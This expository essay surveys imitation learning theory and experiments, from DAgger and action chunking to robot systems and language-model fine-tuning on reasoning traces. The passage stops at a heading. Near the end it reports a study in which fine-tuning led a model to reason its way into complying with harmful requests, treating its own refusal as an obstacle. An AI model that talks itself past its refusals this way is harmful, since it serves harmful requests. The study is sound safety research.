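DAgger is a form of online imitation learning in which the training data gradually fills with situations that follow the machine's mistakes. At the end, the designer keeps the version that performs best in validation.

The improvement in the bound depends on how much harm one wrong action can do. Let $u$ be the most that a wrong action can add to the cost of the task if the expert takes over immediately afterward. If the learner's error rate is $\varepsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$. For example, if the expert can always recover within five steps, $u$ is about 5, and a 1% error rate over 100 steps adds at most about 5 bad steps. But if one wrong turn sends the car off a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound can again be as large as $T^2\varepsilon$.

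Ross and colleagues proved that DAgger finds a policy close to this bound after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $u$ times $T$. The $\varepsilon$ in that guarantee is the error rate of the best single policy over all the situations collected. So DAgger needs a task in which mistakes are recoverable and a network that can reproduce the expert's answers in the unusual situations the learner reaches.

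DAgger also needs an expert who can answer its queries. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that repeatedly switching control between the machine and a person can cause the system to oscillate, which makes it hard for the person to give useful corrections. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the expert decides when to take over and when to hand control back. Getting answers is easier when the expert is a program. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the method to language-model agents, with a teacher policy supplying the answers.

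### When a longer task need not be harder

For years, the standard mathematical argument against behavior cloning was Ross and Bagnell's bound, under which the clone's total error can grow with the square of the task's length. Foster and colleagues showed that this often overstates the problem. Ross and Bagnell started from the clone's error rate per step, while Foster and colleagues worked out how often the clone departs from the expert at any point in a run of the task.

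Suppose there are 1,000 candidate policies, including the expert's own, and each always takes the same action in the same situation. Training rules out any candidate that would have acted differently from the expert anywhere in the recorded drives. If a candidate departs from the expert somewhere in more than 1% of drives, its chance of matching the expert on all of 1,000 recorded drives is less than $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%. Even if all 999 other candidates depart this often, the chance that any of them remains is under 5%. These bounds do not depend on the number of steps in a drive.

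The general result for a consistent expert has the same form. With $n$ demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, and ignoring constant factors,

$$\text{reward lost} \;\lesssim\; R\,\frac{\ln|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $R$ is the most reward that the whole task can pay. If that maximum is fixed, as when a delivery either arrives or doesn't, the length of the task drops out. If every step can pay up to 1, $R$ equals $T$ and the loss grows in proportion to the length, which is the rate that DAgger had offered. This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell. A clone with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ per step might depart from the expert in a share of drives as high as $T\varepsilon$, and each of those drives can cost up to $T$. The newer analysis limits the share of drives with any departure directly, so only the second factor of $T$ remains.

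The result requires that the candidate policies include the expert's and that one policy serve for every step. If the designer trains a separate policy for each step, the number of possible combinations grows so fast that the quadratic dependence on task length returns. It can also return when the expert's choices are partly random and every step gives a reward, unless mistakes are recoverable. Under their conditions, Foster and colleagues also prove that DAgger has no general advantage over behavior cloning, even in tasks where recovery is easy. They still think consulting the expert probably helps in practice, but they say the assumptions in existing theory are too coarse to explain when.

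The first condition fails when the clone cannot represent the expert's policy. Every policy the clone can learn then differs from the expert's somewhere, so more demonstrations cannot push the error rate below a certain floor. Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound assumes a fixed error rate of this kind.

Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, found signs of this in simulated walking. Their expert had the full state of the simulated body, while the clone saw only a few recent observations. The researchers varied the length of the task from 50 to 450 steps and adjusted the results for how well the clones predicted the expert's actions. Behavior cloning lost a clearly larger share of the reward on longer tasks, while DAgger's losses grew less. Foster's group had found little effect of length in similar tasks where the clone could represent the expert. Song and colleagues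 conclude that the clone's inability to represent the expert may be a more fundamental cause of the problem than scarce data. This conclusion is plausible but rests on comparing two separate studies.

### Actions that can only be approximately right

A clone can match a chess move exactly but can only approximate a steering angle, so a clone that drives is slightly off the expert's course from the first step. Whether it stays close to that course depends on whether such errors shrink or grow.

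A stable system settles down by itself after a disturbance, as a hanging pendulum does. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a clone can make errors grow exponentially even in such a system. The system in their proof is stable both when left alone and when the expert controls it, and the expert responds smoothly and predictably. Exponential growth is much worse than quadratic growth. An error that increases by 10% at each step is nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.

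The proof uses two machines that respond differently to the controls, each with its own expert. The demonstrations don't contain enough information to show which machine the clone is controlling. Each expert's steering keeps its own machine steady but would make the other unstable. Doing nothing would be safe on both but would match the demonstrations poorly. So a clone that matches the demonstrations well will destabilize at least one of the machines. In a simulation of such a system, sending random commands or none at all produced larger errors at first, but eventually did better than every policy trained on the expert.

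This first result covers only fairly simple clones, whose actions depend smoothly on the current situation alone and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every situation. More complicated clones can be exceptions to it. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that if the system may be unstable, like a broom balanced on a palm, no method that learns only from ordinary expert demonstrations can always avoid exponential error.

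However, different demonstrations can solve the problem. The same paper proves that simple behavior cloning works if the expert keeps the system stable and the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations around the usual course. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, show that one way to get this range is to add small random disturbances to some of the expert's actions, like nudging the wheel while an instructor drives, and record how the expert responds.

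An engineer can add recoveries to the record by disturbing the expert, without letting the clone practice, so the prediction that a clone will copy recovery poorly depends on how the record is made. People who watched others reach against a robot's push also learned more from seeing large errors. But disturbing the expert works only if the expert can recover and the disturbances are safe, which rules out trying it during surgery.

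### Why predicting several actions at once helps

Most robots trained by imitation now use action chunking, which means they predict a short sequence of actions and carry out some or all of it before observing again. Some act for as long as a second without a new observation, much as the drivers in Xu's experiments changed lanes without seeing the road. Robots usually perform better with chunking, even though observing less often should make them worse at correcting errors, and researchers disagree about why it helps.

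Zhang and colleagues explain the benefit of chunking by stability. A clone that looks at every step reacts to its own small errors and may amplify them. During a chunk it doesn't react, so a stable system has time to settle. They prove that chunking keeps errors from growing exponentially in stable systems, even if the expert's action depends only on the current situation and the clone can see everything relevant.

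Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, emphasize the demonstrator's memory more. A person's next movement depends partly on what they have just done or seen, but most robot policies receive only the latest one or two camera frames. If a person pauses before inserting a gear, for example, the frames during the pause look alike, so a clone with no memory has no way to time the insertion. Predicting the pause and the movement together avoids this problem.

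To test the idea, they trained clones on two kinds of expert in four simulated tasks and kept everything else the same. When the expert's actions depended only on the current situation, the clones generally did best if they took a new observation after every action. When the expert also relied on the past, longer chunks of actions helped. In one furniture-assembly task, using the expert's corrections to reduce compounding error changed the best chunk length much less than changing the type of expert did. Once a clone had a long enough history as input, chunking no longer helped.

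The two groups also disagree about a simulated task in which a robot hangs up a tool. Zhang's group found that chunks helped even when the expert used no memory. Zeng and colleagues suspect that this happened because there were too few demonstrations or because the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time. The clone learned only from the successful attempts, and selecting those could make the expert's actions appear to depend on more than the current situation.

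Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, studied 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. A person's action was easiest to predict from the camera image ten steps earlier, which suggests that people were responding with a delay. Clones that chose one action at a time from an old observation did at least as well as clones that used chunks (sequences of actions), so the robot didn't need to commit to a whole sequence in these tasks. In other tasks, the delay did not fully explain the benefit of chunking. Chunking also helped there because a policy trained on chunks learns to predict an action from observations of many different ages, and it works somewhat like several policies whose errors partly cancel out.

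The theorem about stability still holds. It shows that chunking can help even when the expert has no memory or delay, but the experiments suggest that in many practical tasks the expert's memory and delay account for more of the benefit. I give the most weight to the experiment that changed only the expert, though its direct comparison with compounding error covers only one task.

### Information the learner cannot see

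Privileged information is information that the demonstrator used and the learner cannot observe, such as the demonstrator's memory. It causes a different problem from compounding error and can make the learner fail even at a task with only one step.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain et al., 2020) illustrates it with a game called "poisoned doors." Suppose there are four doors. The first opens only with a fixed code and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and their positions change at random each time. The expert knows which door gives 2 and always opens it.

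The learner sees four identical doors. In the record, the expert never opens the first door and opens each of the other three a third of the time. The best-fitting policy chooses at random among those three, for an average return of (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −0.67. With $N$ doors, the average is $-2(N-3)/(N-1)$, which approaches −2 as doors are added. A learner that ignored the expert and worked out the code by trial and error could earn 1 every time.

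More demonstrations don't help, because they only confirm that the expert uses the three doors equally often. Asking the expert, as DAgger does, doesn't help either, since the expert would name the winning door each time and the answers would average out the same way. Weihs and colleagues prove that whenever several situations look the same to the learner, the best imitation is the average of what the expert does in them. They call the difference between the expert's policy and this average the imitation gap.

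A learner who lacks the expert's information can sometimes find it out, but an expert who already has it has no reason to demonstrate how. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one door hides gold, with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, with a penalty of 100. Listening at the doors reveals where the tiger is but reduces the reward by 1. The expert already knows and never listens, so an imitator picks a door at random and gets −45 on average. A learner that listened first would get 9, ignoring the paper's small discount for delayed rewards.

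They also describe a more practical case, in which people who pick fruit judge its ripeness partly by touch. A robot that learns from them but has no sense of touch should turn a fruit it is unsure about and look at the other side, which the pickers don't need to do. Human experts probably leave out checks that would help a learner for the same reason. A nurse who recognizes an infection at a glance doesn't show a student the slower examination that the student still needs.

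Besides demonstrations, their solution requires the designer to estimate the penalty for exploring and the robot to practice in a simulator. Weihs and colleagues instead have the learner imitate the expert only where it can reproduce the expert's choices, and learn from rewards elsewhere.

Missing information does no harm if the learner can work it out from something else. In *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) consider a driver who reacts to car horns and a self-driving car that has cameras but no microphone. In their simplified example, the positions of the surrounding cars determine whether a horn sounds. With cameras facing in every direction, the self-driving car can match the driver perfectly. Without the side cameras, it does no better than chance. The paper gives an exact test for whether a learner can match an expert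 despite missing information, but the test requires a diagram of what influences what, which a designer may not have.

These results support the earlier prediction that a clone will copy responses to unrecorded cues poorly unless something else in the record reveals the cue. Randomness can make the cue harder to infer. Song and colleagues show that when a simulated body moves predictably, a clone can recover most of the information the expert had by combining successive observations. When they added random disturbances to the body's movements, older observations became less useful, and reinforcement learning did better than copying the expert. They also found that experts trained with more disturbance than the clone would face produced better clones than experts trained at the clone's own level, apparently because their actions depended less on details the clone couldn't observe.

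### When a model treats its own guess as evidence

A model that remembers its past actions can also draw the wrong conclusion from them. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A sequence model, which predicts each item in a record from the items before it, learns from many records of the expert that the opened box contains the prize.

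This is correct as a prediction about the expert. But when the model has to choose a box itself, it has no information about where the prize is and picks one at random. It then predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize, although the true chance is one half. The error arises because the model treats its own random choice like the expert's choice in the record, which was evidence of what the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

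The correct calculation leaves out one factor. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact (where the prize is), $a$ the action and $o$ the outcome. The symbol $\propto$ means "is proportional to."

$$\text{if the expert acted:}\quad P(\theta \mid a,o)\;\propto\; P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

$$\text{if the model acted:}\quad P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\;\propto\; P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

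The factor $P(a\mid\theta)$ is the probability that an expert who knew $\theta$ would take action $a$. It belongs only in the first line. The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an action the model chose without knowing $\theta$, so only the outcome counts as evidence about $\theta$.

The model may not correct itself even after it opens the box and finds a frog, as Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) show in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. In their game, one of five levers is correct, and the expert knows which. After each pull, the player receives a sometimes inaccurate signal of whether the lever was correct.

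Suppose that the expert pulls the correct lever 99% of the time and each wrong lever 0.25% of the time, and that the signal is right 90% of the time. If the clone treats its own pull as the expert's, the pull multiplies the odds that its lever is correct, relative to any other particular lever, by 0.99/0.0025 = 396. A signal that the lever is wrong divides those odds by only 0.9/0.1 = 9. Each failure therefore raises the clone's odds on the wrong lever by a factor of 44.

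In some settings of the game, clones kept pulling the first lever they picked and were still right only a fifth of the time after 2,000 pulls. Clones of a more careless expert did better across a wider range of settings, because a careless expert's pull is weaker evidence of which lever is right. Swamy and colleagues cite reports of the same pattern in self-driving cars, which repeated their previous steering, braking or acceleration.

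Learners trained on their own actions matched the expert whenever the signal was at all informative. Swamy and colleagues prove that such training works over a long enough task if the learner can eventually identify the hidden fact and recover from its early mistakes. Poisoned doors does not meet these conditions because each game ends after one door. Practice can therefore teach a learner to use evidence that the expert never needed, but only if the task provides such evidence.

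### What experiments still have to find out

Foster's group proved that behavior cloning doesn't always get worse as tasks get longer, and Simchowitz's group proved that it sometimes gets exponentially worse. These theorems establish what is possible under their assumptions, but we can't tell from them which kind of task a particular robot faces. The two machines in the exponential proof were designed to be hard, and real robot arms often have low-level controllers that keep them steady.

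To apply the theorems, an engineer has to measure how often the clone makes mistakes in situations its own actions lead to, how quickly the expert can recover from a mistake, and whether small disturbances fade. Tests on held-out recordings of the expert do not measure any of these.

It is harder to find out whether the expert used information missing from the record. In the poisoned doors example, the record of opened doors looks exactly like that of an expert who picks among three doors at random. To tell the two apart, someone has to see what was behind the doors, ask the expert, or let the machine try a few doors.

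## Robots and game programs trained on expert behavior

Engineers encountered the problem of recovery two decades before Ross and Bagnell bounded it. In *ALVINN* (1989), Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University described a neural network that steered a van from camera images. It trained on artificial pictures of roads, then drove 400 meters through a wooded part of the campus at half a meter per second. Pomerleau next wanted the network to learn from a human driver. But a good driver stays in the lane, so the training images never showed how to get back to it. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), he solved this by using a computer to shift each camera image so that the van appeared to be off course, and to calculate the steering that would bring it back. After a few minutes of human driving, the network could steer at up to 20 miles per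 hour.

This fits the prediction that a clone trained on an expert's record learns little about recovering from mistakes. The network didn't need practice to fix the problem because Pomerleau could calculate the right correction with geometry, but few skills allow that kind of calculation.

For *Learning to Fly* (1992), Claude Sammut, Donald Michie and two colleagues had three people each fly the same route 30 times in a simulator, and built decision rules from each pilot's record. The resulting programs, or clones, could take off, fly the route and land. This supports the prediction that clones copy routine responses well, but provides little evidence about unfamiliar flights. In an earlier pole-balancing task, Michie had noticed that a clone could be steadier than the person it copied. He called this the "clean-up effect," and it resembles Goldberg's finding with clinicians.

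### Go with and without human games

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo began by learning to imitate strong human players. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network on about 30 million positions to predict such players' next moves. It predicted the correct move in 57% of positions held back from training. A copy that then practiced by playing earlier versions of itself won more than 80% of its games against the original.

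AlphaGo Zero used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it only the rules, and it played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The team also trained the same kind of network on human games, which made it better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within a day.

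A clone can therefore predict experts' moves better than another program and still play worse. This fits the prediction that a clone needs feedback on results to go far beyond its demonstrators. However, practice was not the only difference, because AlphaGo Zero also searched ahead before every move and trained its network to predict the moves selected by search. Go is also unusually well suited to practice, because the rules determine who won and a program can easily play more games.

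### How a chess model outplayed the people it copied

A chess model has outperformed its demonstrators without any practice. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang, Vincent Zhu and colleagues trained models on the moves of online players whose ratings stayed below a cap. The model with a cap of 1000 played at a rating of about 1500. A player with a 500-point advantage should score roughly 95%. The model capped at 1300 also reached about 1500, but the one capped at 1500 did not clearly exceed its cap.

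The improvement came from how the model chose among moves. If it gives move $i$ a probability of $p_i$, it can play that move with a probability proportional to

$$p_i^{1/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it expects the players to. Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in a position, and the rest split evenly among six different mistakes, at 10% each. At a temperature of 1, the model finds the best move 40% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 73% of the time, and near 0 almost always. The model in effect takes a vote, and players who err in different ways lose to those who agree.

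If 60% of the players made the same mistake, it would win the vote every time. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model capped at 1500 failed to improve because its players' choices were less varied. The earlier prediction allowed, as an exception, that a clone could exceed its demonstrators by averaging out their inconsistencies, but a gain of 500 points is much larger than "exception" suggests. Among weak players, much of the difference in skill seems to come from scattered errors, not from ideas that nobody in the group has.

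### Grading a robot's own attempts

Physical Intelligence, an American company that trains models to control robot arms, has combined demonstration, correction and practice in one system. Its models receive camera images and a written instruction, and they output arm movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, call their method Recap:

1. The model trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations of many tasks, then on demonstrations of one particular task, such as making espresso.
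2. The robot attempts the task. During some attempts an operator watches and takes over when it makes a mistake, as in DAgger's human-controlled variant. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. A second network learns to predict, from the camera images, how many steps remain until success.
4. This network grades each recorded action by whether it brought success closer.
5. The model retrains on all the data, good and bad, with the grade as an extra input.
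6. At work, the robot always receives the input "Advantage: positive," which asks for the kind of action that earned a good grade.

The grades spread the final result over the actions that led to it. A robot may grip part of an espresso machine at a bad angle and fail only later, when it tries to insert the part. A mark of "failure" on the whole attempt doesn't show that the grip was to blame. Let $S_t$ be the number of steps that the second network expects to remain at step $t$. Leaving out a scaling factor, the grade compares this number with the one 50 steps later, which is one second:

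$$\text{grade}_t = S_t - S_{t+50} - 50$$

If the estimated number of steps remaining falls from 1,000 to 930 in one second, during which the robot takes 50 steps, it has made 70 steps' worth of progress and the grade is +20. If the estimate falls only to 990, the grade is −40. For most tasks, the team set the passing grade so that about 40% of the data from the robot's attempts counted as positive. The team always counted operators' corrections as positive because it assumed that experts correct well.

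The model still learns by predicting recorded actions, as in behavior cloning, but the grade adds feedback on results, which an ordinary record of demonstrations lacks.

Amin and colleagues compared models at four stages: after general training by imitation, after general training with grades, after further demonstrations of the task, and after the robot's own attempts. The models did best on every task after the robot's own attempts. The table shows what these attempts added to the task demonstrations. Throughput is the number of successes per hour, so it reflects both speed and reliability.

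| Task | Unassisted attempts | Attempts with corrections | Change from demonstrations | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 600 | None | Throughput up about 50% | Over 90% |
| Varied laundry (tested on button-up shirts) | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved | Below 90% |
| Espresso | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved | Over 90% |
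| Cardboard boxes | 1,200 | 720 | Throughput about doubled | About 90% for folding and for labeling |

Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), an article on the company's website, claims that the espresso success rate also more than doubled. If failures fell by half to under 10%, the robot was already succeeding roughly 80% of the time, a rate that can't double, so the two claims can't describe the same comparison. The article may be comparing the final robot with an earlier stage of training.

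### How much of the gain came from practice

The last stage added data as well as practice. The espresso robot, for example, had over 800 more episodes to learn from. Nobody trained a robot on 800 extra demonstrations instead, so the main comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the robot making its own mistakes. In a later comparison on T-shirts and shorts, the team left out the unassisted attempts and kept the demonstrations and corrections. That robot did worse than one trained on everything, but it also had less data.

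The design of the reward matters too. The robot loses one point for each step until it finishes, so the reward favors speed, which is also what throughput measures. On T-shirts and shorts, the robot was already close to the maximum success rate after demonstrations, and practice mainly made it faster. The demonstrations seem to have taught it most of what it needed to fold them. On espresso and varied laundry, practice and corrections also prevented many failures, which is better evidence that the demonstrations had left something out.

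Practice alone wasn't enough for the robot. Amin and colleagues applied two established reinforcement learning methods to the same T-shirt data, and neither readily improved on the robot that had learned from demonstrations. How a learner uses its results can evidently matter as much as having them. Beane's residents also found this when surgeons corrected them constantly but gave them few chances to try again.

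The corrections also had limits. Taking over from a moving robot disrupts the task, and operators vary in how well they do it. Operators can fix a large mistake, but they can't easily show the robot how to be slightly quicker throughout. As the T-shirt robot approached the speed of the people who had demonstrated the task, operators found it hard to correct at all.

The team also tested whether practice could remove one specific fault. They laid out a T-shirt so that the robot often folded it with the collar facing down, and counted a fold as a success only if the collar faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues credit this to practice without any corrections, but their appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment. The result shows that practice and corrections together can remove a fault, but not whether practice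 alone would have done so.

These robots practiced hundreds of times, while AlphaGo Zero played millions of games. Hundreds were enough because the robots had already learned from demonstrations how to succeed on some attempts. Amin and colleagues describe their robots' exploration as largely greedy, meaning that the robots rarely try anything very different from what they already do. A robot that started with random movements would probably never make an espresso, so it would have no success to learn from.

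The tasks chosen also limit what the results can show. A person can tell within minutes whether a box is properly folded, and a folded box is much the same anywhere, so the results don't test Collins's prediction about actions that depend on local custom.

### One model in place of several specialists

The 2025 robots were specialists that had each practiced one kind of task. In April 2026 Physical Intelligence introduced π0.7, a general model that performed the same tasks without separate training for each. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) report in *π0.7* that it succeeded about as often as the specialists and completed more per hour on varied laundry and boxes.

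The model learned by imitation from an unusual mixture of data: human demonstrations, failed attempts, videos of people doing tasks, and episodes recorded while earlier models were working, including the specialists' practice. Each robot episode was labeled with its duration, and people rated its quality from 1 to 5 and marked the parts that contained a mistake. When the robot works, its instructions specify a quality of 5, no mistakes, and a speed that only about 15% of the recorded episodes reached.

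The model matched models that had practiced, though it did no practice of its own. Its training data included episodes from specialists that had already practiced, so the result is weaker evidence for imitation alone than it first appears. Ai and colleagues call this "distillation." Similarly, an apprentice can copy a master's finished technique without repeating the years of trial and error that someone needed to develop it.

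To test how much the earlier episodes mattered, Ai and colleagues trained a version of the model without any episodes that robots had recorded on their own. It did worse on every task, and the gap was largest in throughput, where the specialists had also gained most from practice. This is good evidence, though not proof, that the general model benefited from the specialists' practice. The excluded data also came from ordinary models, and it contained many failures and odd situations that may have been useful for other reasons. A cleaner test would remove only the specialists' episodes and replace them with an equal number from robots that had never practiced.

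Specialists may also be easier for a model to copy than people are. A person controlling a robot can respond to something the cameras miss. A specialist chose its actions from the robot's camera images and joint positions, which π0.7 also receives, so those actions should depend less on information that π0.7 lacks.

The labels helped even when all the data came from humans. Ai and colleagues sorted operators' laundry demonstrations by quality and speed, and trained models on the best 30%, 50% or 80%, or on all of them. Adding the weaker demonstrations could make the model worse if they were unlabeled, but with labels the model kept improving as the data grew, even though the average quality fell. Andrieux and Proteau's students likewise learned more from a mixture of performances when they knew in advance how good each one was.

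This is consistent with the prediction that a clone won't exceed its demonstrators without feedback on results, because each quality label is feedback on a result. Asking for the speed of the fastest 15% would also tend to make the robot quicker than its average demonstrator. π0.7 shows that a robot can learn from others' attempts, once someone has recorded and graded them, without doing the practicing itself.

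### Unfamiliar arms and reversed instructions

Ai and colleagues tested whether the model could do more than repeat what it had seen by having it fold shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms. All the folding data came from other robots, mostly smaller and lighter ones. People operating those robots often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but the model picked up the cloth from straight above, which better suited the long, heavy UR5e arms.

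For comparison, the researchers recruited ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had spent an average of 375 hours controlling robots. None had folded a shirt with these arms. Each made three attempts without a warm-up.

| | Average progress through the task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | 90.9% | 80.6% |
| π0.7 | 85.6% | 80% |

In this test, a second model generated pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, and π0.7 did worse without them. The operators made only 30 attempts, so their true success rate could easily be more than ten points higher or lower. (Thirty attempts that either succeed or fail can't give exactly 80.6%, so the count or the scoring must differ slightly from the description.) The operators were also new to folding shirts with these arms, so the result doesn't show how the model would compare with people who had practiced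 that task for a week.

Still, the new grip would have surprised anyone who expected a clone to repeat recorded movements. The result favors chunking theory, which predicts that familiar parts can work in a new arrangement, over the Dreyfus brothers' view that a network will go wrong in such cases. The evidence is only moderate because, as Ai and colleagues acknowledge, a dataset this large may contain related skills under other labels, so they can't be sure what was new to the model. They also report that success often exceeds 90% on familiar tasks but falls to between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot.

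Ai and colleagues tested whether robots would follow instructions that contradicted their training data. In the data for clearing a table, robots always put trash in the trash bin and dishes in a separate tub, so a model could learn the habit and ignore the instruction. When told to do the reverse, earlier models struggled, while π0.7 did much better. The team had also recorded robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave, but never from the microwave to the fridge. π0.7 needed the generated pictures to succeed at that task.

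The variety of the data probably explains part of this. In a separate test on short, unfamiliar tasks, removing the most varied 20% of the robot data hurt performance much more than removing a random 20%. This supports the prediction that a clone learns what matters only to the extent that the recorded cases vary. At least for household objects, it also weakens the Dreyfus brothers' suspicion that even varied cases wouldn't be enough.

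### Telling a robot the next step

People can also coach π0.7 in words. A single request to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer would not work, because the job has too many steps and its robot data contained no examples of it. But when a person gave one instruction at a time, such as "open the air fryer," it could often finish the job. Ai and colleagues then trained a model on the recorded instructions to give them automatically. On five tasks, the robot did roughly as well with this model as with a live coach, and nobody had to demonstrate the movements.

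In *CoachSI* (November 2026), Tao, Zhang and colleagues asked whether a robot in a simulated kitchen could learn from a coach and then work without one. Their models usually completed single steps, with success rates of 79% and 86%, but often got stuck partway through longer tasks. Once a model had stalled, it made no progress over the next 320 time steps in 97% of continuations.

Naming the correct next step made a stalled model 4.6 times as likely to complete that step, raising the success rate by 10.5 percentage points, from about 3% to about 13%. Rewording the original instruction had no clear effect, and naming a wrong step made success at the whole task less likely, so the content of the advice mattered. But most stalls continued even with the right advice, so Tao and colleagues' conclusion that the models lacked "not a skill but the next step" is too strong. Some of the stalled robots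 may have been in positions that their skills couldn't handle.

The coach was itself an AI model, which looked at the camera images and chose the next step from a prepared list. Tao and colleagues kept the attempts that succeeded with coaching, replaced the coach's instructions with the original one, and trained a robot model on them. They compared this with training on the same amount of data from other sources, and tested the models without a coach on 18 tasks in new kitchens:

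| Source of the added data | Success without a coach |
|---|---|
| No added training | 47.4% |
| Human demonstrations | 49.4% |
| The model's own successes | 51.9% |
| Successes with a coach that saw camera images | 56.8% |
| Successes with a coach that read a description of the scene | 59.3% |

This comparison avoids the main weakness of the espresso experiment because it used equal amounts of data. A third of the coached successes began in situations where the model failed on its own, so the model could learn something from them that it could not learn from its unaided successes. Keeping the coach on during the test, without any further training, lowered success to 41.9%, because the coach also interrupted attempts that would have succeeded. Advice can hurt people in a similar way, as Kalyuga and Sweller found when apprentices kept studying worked examples they no longer needed.

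The low score for human demonstrations needs to be interpreted more cautiously. The model had already trained on demonstrations from the same collection, so more of them may have taught it little. Tao and colleagues also froze the part of the model that produces movements and updated only the part that predicts what will happen next. A demonstration could therefore teach the model the order of steps, but not better movements.

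The coach gave the robots something close to feedback, naming a step without explaining the reason for it. Someone had also written the list of steps in advance, and breaking a task into steps is part of how experts teach. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a robot can turn well-timed instructions into a habit if it carries them out itself and then trains on the attempts that worked.

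## Language models trained on expert text and judgment

Language models now solve famous open problems in mathematics. These problems had no recorded solutions for the models to repeat, though the models may have learned their methods from people. Developers rarely disclose the training data for their strongest models, so it is hard to tell which part of the training produced which ability. Most of the evidence on this question comes from smaller models that researchers trained in several ways and compared.

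A language model typically learns in three stages. It first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which includes blunders and corrections as well as polished work. Developers then train it further on a smaller set of questions with good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Both stages use the behavior cloning formula, and in SFT the demonstrator is whoever wrote the answers, often a stronger model. In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a program or another model scores them.

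### Copying answers and copying reasoning

In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on answers from ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated the models' answers about as highly as ChatGPT's own, but targeted tests showed that the models had picked up ChatGPT's style much more than its abilities. Later work found that how much a model learns from a stronger one depends heavily on whether it is trained on the stronger model's reasoning or only on its answers.

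*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, a model previously trained only to predict text, separately on each of four sets of about 20,000 examples. Three sets covered the same math problems. The first had short solutions written by people, the second had solutions written by a larger model, and the third had the larger model's solutions preceded by its exploratory reasoning, including checks and abandoned attempts. The fourth set contained reasoning about Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

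| Training examples | Competition math (AIME 2024) | Graduate science (GPQA-Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 44.1% | 37.5% |
| Human-written solutions | 14.0% | 38.4% | 20.4% |
| Model's solutions only | 17.0% | 48.3% | 40.3% |
| Model's solutions with reasoning | 66.0% | 63.3% | 55.1% |
| Countdown with reasoning | 41.7% | 53.0% | 43.8% |

Without the exploratory reasoning, nearly all of the gain in competition math disappeared. This strongly supports the prediction that a clone won't copy deliberation unless the record includes it. The Countdown result suggests that the model learned general habits such as checking and backtracking, because the game involves little math beyond arithmetic. But examples with reasoning are also much longer, so the model had more text to learn from.

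The human-written solutions were often short and sometimes skipped steps, like the surgeons' explanations of a colonoscopy. Solutions like these also leave out most of the false starts. The solutions varied in quality too, so their poor results don't mean that copying human reasoning is a bad idea.

The student model's ability also mattered. Ren and colleagues gave the same reasoning examples to smaller models, and the smallest, with 1.7 billion adjustable connections, gained little or got worse. It kept writing long responses without becoming much better at solving problems, which resembles the 2023 finding. The length of training mattered too. After one pass through the data, the model with 14 billion connections had become worse at some tasks outside math, but after eight passes it was better at most of them than before training, so researchers who stopped early could easily have concluded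 that imitation doesn't generalize.

Training on the reasoning examples made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Afterward, the 14-billion-parameter model reasoned its way into complying (for instance, "for educational purposes") in 67.3% of its responses to such requests, compared with 31.0% after training on solutions alone and 6.3% before any fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles and treated its own refusal as an obstacle.

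### When the rules change

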